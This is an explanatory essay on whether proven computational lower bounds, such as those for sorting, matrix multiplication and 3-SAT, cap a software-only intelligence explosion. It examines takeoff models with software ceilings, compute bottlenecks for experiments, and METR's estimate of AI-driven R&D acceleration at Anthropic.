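# What proven computational lower bounds imply for software-only intelligence explosions

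## Software-only intelligence explosions and computational lower bounds

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates even though the stock of computer chips stays fixed. A computational lower bound is a theorem that any program solving a particular problem must do at least a certain amount of work. A fixed stock of chips can do only a fixed amount of work per day. If everything an AI system does requires some minimum amount of work, better software can increase what those chips accomplish only up to a limit, and a forecast of the explosion should include that limit.

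Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They separate hardware advances, meaning more or better chips, from software advances, which cover everything else AI researchers work on: algorithms, model architectures, training data, training methods, practice environments, research management, and the ordinary code around a model that lets it look things up or run programs. Software gets the attention because an improved AI system can start work on its successor almost at once, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

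This loop increases software efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing yields. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the machines it already owns. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer's chips could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers.

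Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast good ideas run out. Forecasters express this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest models, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, though they call the data limited. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

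Much depends on r staying there. Chan and colleagues discuss frictions that slow the search for better software: diminishing returns, shortages of computing and data for research, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more. Most of the published argument is also about such frictions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for instance, treats AI research as a product of cognitive labor and computing for experiments, and examines how far one can substitute for the other. A lower bound is a different kind of obstacle because, where it applies, the better software does not exist.

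### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the rules of the game

Computer scientists describe how demanding a computation is by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the example of multiplying two n-digit numbers. The grade-school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the work, while more advanced methods need only slightly more than n steps. For the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, the fastest method Aaronson could cite takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. Theorists call a method efficient if its number of steps stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ, which doubles every time n goes up by one.

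An upper bound is a number of steps in which some known algorithm can solve a problem. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's n true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, so 2ⁿ is an upper bound. In 1985, Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a better algorithm for 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each. Its number of steps grows as φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. With 30 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about a billion to about two million.

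Exhibiting one algorithm is enough to prove an upper bound. A lower bound is an amount of computation that every algorithm for the problem needs, including algorithms nobody has thought of, so it is much harder to prove. Wolfram, in *Lower bounds [on computational complexity]*, observes that most of the general lower bounds known when he wrote rest on simple arguments about information content, such as the argument that sorting n objects takes at least about n steps because a program has to look at each object at least once.

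Sometimes the upper and lower bounds meet, which settles the question. The best-known recent case is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, others had reached about 2.371 by 2024, and OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then built an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4. In November OpenAI supplied the matching lower bound. As Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, its theorem puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, so no algorithm of the permitted kind can have a lower one.

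Every lower bound holds only within a model of computation, a set of rules about which steps an algorithm may take and how to count them. The matrix theorem allows only exact additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, so it doesn't cover algorithms that round their numbers. Sorting shows how much the model can matter. If a program can learn about its items only by comparing two at a time, sorting a million of them takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can go through them once, count how many times each mark appears, and write the marks out in order. The bound doesn't apply to this program because it never compares two items.

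Aaronson points out that whether a problem requires polynomial or exponential resources hardly depends on such details of the model, though quantum computers may be an exception. But forecasters care whether the remaining gains amount to a factor of ten or a factor of a thousand, and a factor of ten can easily depend on those details.

Most bounds also concern the worst case, the hardest input of each size, so on their own they don't establish how much computation everyday inputs require. Cook notes that one can often beat exhaustive search on a particular formula, and that the theoretical question is whether one can always do so. Inputs that arise in practice tend to have structure that a program can use. Large systems of linear equations, for example, often consist mostly of zeros, and skipping the zeros can save far more work than any clever multiplication scheme. Some lower bounds do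 apply to typical inputs, such as the one for sorting by comparisons, which holds on average as well as in the worst case.

### Constant factors and galactic algorithms

An algorithm's growth rate leaves out the constant factor. Suppose one algorithm multiplies n × n matrices in n³ steps and another takes 10 × n^2.807 steps, where 2.807 is Strassen's exponent. The second has the better growth rate, but it is faster only when n^0.193 exceeds 10, which happens at about 155,000 rows. A commenter on Lipton (2010), *Galactic Algorithms*, calculated this figure to show how careful tuning of the ordinary method reduces Strassen's advantage. The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher replied that when students program both methods without such tuning, Strassen's is faster from sizes in the tens. Both can be right, because the crossover point depends on the constant, which varies with the chip and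 the effort put into the competing program.

Richard Lipton's essay calls the extreme cases galactic algorithms, a term Ken Regan coined. Their running times grow more slowly than their rivals', but they are never used in practice because they are faster only on inputs too large ever to occur. Lipton repeats David Johnson's joke that an algorithm whose running time is the 70th power of the graph's size would be preferable, for any graph that fits into the known universe, to one family of graph algorithms whose running time includes an enormous constant.

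In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that 3-SAT does not require exponential time, refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which theorists had relied on for years. For any small ε > 0, there is an algorithm whose running time grows as 2^(εn), apart from a polynomial factor. The 1985 algorithm's φⁿ equals 2^(0.694n), so the new method's running time grows much more slowly. However, Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the parameters in OpenAI's paper and found that the new algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

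That threshold is a number with more than 39,000 digits. For a formula with 100 variables, the new algorithm tries up to 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, while the 1985 algorithm needs about φ¹⁰⁰ steps, or 8 × 10²⁰. Each step in either algorithm takes at most about as long as reading the formula once. The new algorithm is therefore slower by a factor of more than a billion, despite its better growth rate, and the gap widens with every added variable for any formula that a computer could hold.

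Lipton insists that such algorithms are still worth having, because their techniques can lead to usable ones, hardware can change in their favor, and they can disprove a conjectured lower bound, as this one did. For a forecast of AI progress, the caution about constants also applies to lower bounds. A theorem that the computation a task requires must *eventually* grow like n² may still allow a thousandfold reduction at the sizes that chips handle. A bound is more useful when it comes with its constant, because one can then calculate it for a real input size. Maier reports that OpenAI's matrix paper proves such a bound, showing that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upward, not counting additions.

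### Where a language model spends its computing

Whether any of these theorems applies to AI depends on which computations AI chips perform. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications" in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, about 8,000 of them in a large model. In each layer, it multiplies these lists by large tables of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

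Running a model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training takes three times as much, because the chips must also work out how the error would change with each parameter and each intermediate result. This gives the rule of thumb, derived in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At its peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, one Nvidia H100 chip would take about 190 years to train this model, and ten thousand would take about a week.

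The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each position in a text with the others. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs, so the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length. With the usual proportions, attention takes T/(8D) times as much arithmetic as the other matrix products, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. At D = 8,000 the two are equal at about 64,000 tokens, so attention is a small share of the arithmetic for a short text but the largest share for a text as long as a book.

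A chip has to move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units as well as do the arithmetic, and both take time. An H100 can perform close to 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a computation does fewer than that per byte, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Multiplying large matrices keeps them busy because each number fetched is used in many multiplications. Attention often leaves them idle when a model is generating text, because for each new token the chip has to reread stored data about all the earlier text. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), in systems that serve many users at once, arithmetic limits the matrix products and memory bandwidth limits the attention reads.

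A theorem that counts only multiplications leaves out the time and energy spent moving data. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that in one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, matrix-type operations made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61.0% of the running time. The other 0.2% of the arithmetic took 39% of the time. Engineers have since removed a good part of that waste, so the exact shares can't be assumed to hold for current systems, but memory traffic still uses substantial resources. *SweetSpot* (2026), a model of the energy that language models use, starts from the observation that on modern AI chips, moving data increasingly takes more energy than computing with it.

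Training repeats the same steps many times. The model processes a batch of text, and the program measures how badly it predicted each next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The computation for a whole run scales with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer can reduce it without a faster algorithm for matrix multiplication. A training method that lets the model learn as much from a tenth of the text cuts the computation by a factor of ten. So does using a model with a tenth of the parameters, if it can be made to perform as well.

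### What a theorem would have to show

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability grows once AI does AI research. Such a model needs an explicit or implicit assumption about the software ceiling, which is the highest software efficiency attainable on given hardware, usually stated as a multiple of today's. The question is whether any theorem rules out the gains that takeoff models assume. To do so, the theorem must give a numerical limit below the assumed gain. For example, a theorem that allows a thousandfold gain does not rule out a forecast of a hundredfold gain.

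To supply such a number, a theorem would have to bound the work that takes time and energy on real chips, and hold at the sizes real models use. It would also have to concern a computation that AI systems cannot avoid, which is the harder condition to meet. Lower bounds apply to specific problems, such as finding the exact product of two matrices. But developers want a system that writes good code or proves theorems, and they are free to build it with smaller matrices, fewer of them, rounded numbers or some other design.

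Some computations provably cannot be made faster. For example, it has been proved that no algorithm can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4 in exact arithmetic. New ideas will not change this, although changing the assumptions, such as exact arithmetic, might.

Far more often, a speedup is only *believed* to be impossible. The standard example is a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, which would show that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) explains that if P and NP differ, then 3-SAT and the many problems equivalent to it (the NP-complete problems) all need more than polynomial time in the worst case. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP differ. Proof lagged far behind this assumption.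 In 2010, Lipton had remarked that anyone who showed that SAT needs even slightly more than n steps would become famous. Such beliefs can be well founded and still fail, as the belief that 3-SAT takes exponential time did in October 2026.

For many computations, neither a theorem nor a consensus settles whether a much faster algorithm exists. Nobody knows, for example, whether 3-SAT has an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps, a growth rate between polynomial and exponential. Whether some future method could train a model as capable as today's best with a thousandth of the computing is even less well defined, because "as capable" has no mathematical definition. Theorems can apply only to parts of the problem that do, such as the matrix products, the attention step, the traffic to and from memory, and the number of examples that learning requires.

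## Where a limit on software enters takeoff models

Most takeoff models compress all of AI software into one number, the software efficiency S, and calculate how fast it grows. Their usual equation comes from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, such as 5% a month. R is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ measures diminishing returns to parallel work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as S grows. With β = 0.25, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by about 16% unless research effort rises.

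Growth stays steady only if R rises just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. S then grows λ/β times as fast as R, so λ/β is the returns to research, r. Forecasters can estimate r from history by comparing growth in the number of researchers with growth in efficiency.

Once AI systems do all the research, R is proportional to S, because more efficient software runs more researchers on the same chips. Putting R = kS into the equation gives

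growth rate of S = a · k^λ · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (that is, r > 1), the growth rate rises with S and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. (A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they hinder each other.) Each doubling of S then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 months and the tenth about 12 days. The total never exceeds about 19 months, however many doublings one includes, so the equation, taken literally, gives infinitely efficient software by then.

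That can't happen, so r has to fall below 1 at some point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that progress will eventually hit computational and physical limits, and that it is uncertain how far away those limits are. Even their modest forecast of a tenfold acceleration requires about 8.5 doublings, a gain of more than 300-fold. A theorem that capped S at 100 times its starting value would rule out that forecast, however high r was at the start.

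### A takeoff model with a software ceiling

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add a ceiling to this equation. Their simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips then stays fixed. Research effort combines the AI systems' cognitive labor with computing for experiments, and in the middle case the two have equal weight. Doubling the labor alone therefore multiplies research effort by √2, about 1.4. If α is the weight of labor, the returns to research become r = λα/β. With λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 1.2.

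Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how quickly depends on the difference between the exponents. The averages that Chan and colleagues use imply an r of about 1.4, which isn't much higher than in Davidson and Houlden's middle case. Progress accelerates far more steeply, though, because the difference between the exponents is 0.39 rather than 0.05. In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the last.

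Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r every time S doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting level and the ceiling. Progress slows from then on, so the ceiling affects the forecast long before software reaches it. They concede that this straight-line decline could be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much earlier, for example if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

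The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Combined exponent on labor, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the pace of the first fully automated research divided by the pace from 2020 to 2024. Surveys of AI researchers suggested values between 10 and 28. The equation gives about 15, because 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

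They base r on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 4 because more efficient training also yields more capable systems and because the estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer use the easy ideas that each larger generation of hardware brings.

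The last reduction in r, from 1.7 to 1.2, depends on the assumed limit on software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and will cover about three of them by 2030, with r falling by 0.17 for each. Their guess about the limit therefore affects the forecast through both the starting value of r and its later decline.

The model gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten. These years measure total progress at recent rates. The authors attribute half of that progress to more computing, so three years of progress from software alone means six years' worth of software improvements. In a variant of the model, developers use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs so that training doesn't hold up research, and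 the probabilities barely change. Compressing ten years into one would require both a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude away and an r that stays favorable until software is close to that ceiling.

### How they estimated the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden begin with the claim that no software could make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Hardly anyone would dispute this informal lower bound, but it provides no number. To get one, they compare AI training with human learning.

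By their estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a person. Both figures are uncertain, so they put this gap at two to six factors of ten. They then estimate how far learning could improve on the human example:

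| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| More training data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

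The low figures multiply to about four factors of ten and the high figures to about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to ten, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling on efficiency six to 16 factors of ten above that of the software that first automates AI research, or a million to ten quadrillion times as high.

No step of this estimate uses a theorem from complexity theory. The first row of the table comes from an empirical rule that a language model of a given size learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the rule applied to brains, a system could match human performance with about 30,000 times less training computation. The authors doubt that the rule carries over exactly.

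Davidson estimated the gains beyond the brain by interviewing people about what might be possible, asking them to guess how large each gain could be, and having others review the results. One reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times when known physical limits would also allow 3 million. Davidson agreed that this estimate, which covers every improvement nobody has thought of, has especially little support.

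Davidson and Houlden describe their uncertainty about all the inputs as massive, and as "especially large" for the distance to the ceiling. The researcher Lukas Finnveden commented that this input deserves a wider range, and Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty is much greater than the simulation allows. Raising the top of the range would mainly make the most extreme outcomes more likely. Davidson and Houlden also give a reason to suspect that the range is too high, which is that the gains they list would far exceed any recorded improvement in training efficiency. The best-documented improvement, for performance at the level of the 2019 language model GPT-2, was about a hundredfold in three years.

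That comparison mixes two kinds of gain. The hundredfold improvement measures how much less computing developers needed to reach the same performance. The ceiling in the model limits how much more capable a system could become with the same amount of training computation. Lower bounds usually limit how far computing can be reduced for a fixed task. Even if a theorem showed that no program could match today's best model with less than half of today's computing, developers might still use all of that computing to build a far better model, and S would keep rising.

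S can rise in this way because Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as doubling S if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would. Some improvements do this by reducing the compute needed to run the same system, and lower bounds on the system's computations could limit these improvements. Others produce a more capable researcher, and no theorem translates a researcher's ability into a number of copies. When Davidson and Houlden count only reductions in the compute needed to run a system, they put r between about 1 and 2, so they still consider acceleration fairly likely.

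*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an earlier essay from the research organization Forethought, shows what a physical lower bound contributes to such an estimate. It estimates that software could improve by about 13 factors of ten, with a range from nine to 17. It uses the same comparison with the brain and much the same list of further gains, so the two estimates are not independent.

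For chips, the essay derives a limit on energy efficiency from physics. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. The essay assumes about ten erasures per arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers, so a joule could power at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so their efficiency could improve by at most about 6.5 orders of magnitude. This bound holds only within a model of computation in which operations erase information. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could exceed it.

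### How one slow step can hold back the rest

Since lower bounds apply to particular computations, a takeoff model can use them only if it divides S into parts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do this in a simple way. Suppose an AI system needs two processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and the computing costs of the two add up. The overall efficiency A then satisfies

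1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes start out using one unit of compute each and researchers cut the second's use by a factor of 100, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. If the second process used no compute, efficiency would exactly double. Any further gain has to come from the first process. If a theorem rules out improving it, the whole system can become at most twice as efficient, however much the second process improves.

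Some parts have little room to improve for simpler reasons. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses 50% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, better code can at most double the model's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI systems rapidly improve whatever they are good at improving and then stall on the rest.

A lower bound's effect on the software ceiling depends on the share of computing it covers. A step that takes a tenth of the computing and can't be made more efficient limits the total gain to a factor of ten, unless developers find a design that avoids that step.

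### The shortage of computing for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips fixes the computing available for these tests. A shortage of experiments would limit research effort, R, while a software ceiling limits S.

How much this matters depends on whether more researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu calculate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, additional labor can replace computing, and progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, as in the basic equation. Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of exactly 1.

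If σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a maximum. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights on labor and computing, infinitely many researchers would only double research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became *easier* to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ comes from what AI companies buy. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily substitute between labor and computing will buy more computing per employee. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing, and computing per employee rose even faster. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that labor can easily replace computing.

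A second version of the analysis accounts for the growing size of the best models. A test on a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger, so Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the largest scale a company could run with its research computing. This version's estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't help either, because they let the same computing do more but raise the standard set by the best models in equal proportion.

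The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing for research. They assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold. If it changed over time, both could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments per company never changed.

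One reason to doubt the figure is an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The first result also depends on how one calculates the price of computing. With a different calculation, Whitfill and Wu obtain 0.89, which is too close to the dividing line of 1 to tell which side the true value is on.

In a 2025 essay, as Davidson and Houlden summarize it, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one factor of ten of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several factors of ten. A ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would cut short many of Davidson and Houlden's scenarios, but it would hardly matter on Erdil and Barnett's view, because progress would fade before reaching it.

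Those who consider experiments a weaker constraint point out that researchers already predict the behavior of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve such predictions. AI systems could also concentrate on improvements that require little computing. Davidson and Houlden add that software has kept improving even though the number of experiments at the largest scale has not risen. Companies have bought far more computing over the years, but the largest models have grown with it.

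The historical argument shows that progress doesn't require ever more large experiments. It is weaker evidence about a sudden jump in labor, which would leave each researcher with fewer experiments than anyone has observed. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, while Davidson and Houlden's scenario multiplies the number of researchers by 30 and their speed by another 30.

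A fixed supply of chips could also limit the use of new algorithms. Some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available. AI researchers might then discover better methods that they couldn't use until they had more chips. In a takeoff model, this would look like a software ceiling, but it wouldn't follow from a theorem, and more hardware would lift it.

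### Measurements of the feedback loop at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop is now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or people.

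Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop would need. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been increasing.

In November 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR published a more direct assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

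On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the factor to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

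If a faster pace came from more chips, it would not be evidence of a feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

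Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous.

If software were close to its ceiling, the same research effort would yield less and less progress. METR found the opposite trend and, as Lorica notes, no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a ceiling just above today's software, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is a thousand or a trillion times higher, because r could still be well above 1 in either case.

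## How lower bounds are proved and why strong ones are rare

A lower bound could reveal a limit that is still too distant to affect measured progress, but mathematicians have few ways to prove one. Take the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow notes that to prove no efficient program solves such problems, mathematicians would have to show that a neural network fails at them with every possible set of weights. They would then have to rule out infinitely many other kinds of program.

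The easiest lower bounds to prove depend only on how much an algorithm has to read and write, not on how it works. Suppose a program must decide whether a list of n bits contains a 1. If it answers "no" without reading one of the positions, then changing that position to a 1 makes the answer wrong, but the program still reads the same bits and answers "no". So any correct program has to read all n bits in the worst case. Similarly, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least about n² steps, because the program has to read 2n² numbers and write n². This argument applies to almost every problem, but it never gives a bound larger than the combined size of the input and output.

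### Sorting by comparisons

A better bound for sorting comes from counting the possible orders. Three items can arrive in six orders. Two comparisons, each with two possible results, have at most four combinations of results, so at least two of the six orders produce the same combination. The program will rearrange both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. Sorting three items therefore takes at least three comparisons.

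A sequence of k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and n items have n! = 1 × 2 × … × n possible orders. Sorting them therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about n log₂ n − 1.44n. For a million items, this is 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, a textbook method that sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, never needs more than 18.95 million. Better software could cut that maximum by at most about 2.4%.

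Forecasters would like a ceiling this tight for AI, but this bound covers only comparisons, so it sets no minimum on the time a program spends moving items in memory.

Checking a list for duplicates has the same lower bound, although the answer is only yes or no. A program can't rule out that two neighbors in sorted order are equal unless it has compared them directly. Once it has compared every such pair, it can determine the whole order, so it has made enough comparisons to sort the list. This argument works because the program can get information about the items only by comparing them. When programs may also inspect the bits of each item, the problem becomes far harder to analyze, and nobody proved a comparable result until November 2026.

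### Diagonalization and the time hierarchy

Diagonalization gives lower bounds that cover all programs by constructing a problem on which every fast program makes at least one mistake. In one such problem, the input is the text of a program, n characters long. The correct answer is "no" if that program, run on its own text, answers "yes" within n³ steps, and "yes" otherwise.

Suppose a program Q performs this task in at most n³ steps. When Q is given its own text, it finishes in time, and the correct answer is the opposite of whatever Q answers. Q is therefore wrong about its own text, so no program can perform the task within n³ steps. A program with slightly more time can perform it by following the instructions.

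Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. They modeled computation with the Turing machine, a simple mathematical description of a computer. The theorem implies that raising a time limit by enough always makes more problems solvable, and in particular that some problems require exponential time.

The task above is artificial, but theorists can show that familiar problems are also hard by using a reduction, which translates one problem into another so that a fast algorithm for the second would give a fast algorithm for the first. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used a reduction in 1981 to prove that determining the winner from a given position in chess, generalized to n-by-n boards, takes exponential time. The theorem concerns perfect analysis of the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so it hasn't kept programs from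 beating every human at ordinary chess.

Diagonalization constructs problems that are hard because solving them amounts to simulating every faster program. Generalized chess can encode such simulations, but nobody has found a way to encode them in 3-SAT or in the arithmetic of a language model.

### Almost every function is hard to compute

To prove many lower bounds, theorists replace programs with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one, and a circuit's size is its number of gates. Since a gate can combine its two inputs in only 16 ways, they can count all circuits of a given size.

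Claude Shannon used this fact in 1949 to show that most functions need enormous circuits. A function of 20 bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit with 30,000 gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds and takes its two inputs from among the 20 input bits and the outputs of the 30,000 gates. There are therefore fewer than 2^33.75 possibilities per gate and fewer than 2^1,012,500 circuits, so these circuits can compute at most one in 2^36,000 of the functions. In general, nearly every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates.

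Almost all of these functions are tables of random bits with no rule shorter than the table itself, and nobody would want to compute them. Theorists want bounds for explicit functions, which an efficient program can compute. Their main method for these was gate elimination. They fix an input bit at 0 or 1 and show that several gates become unnecessary. For example, an AND gate is unnecessary when one of its inputs is always 0. If they can remove three gates this way for each of the n inputs, the circuit must have had at least 3n gates.

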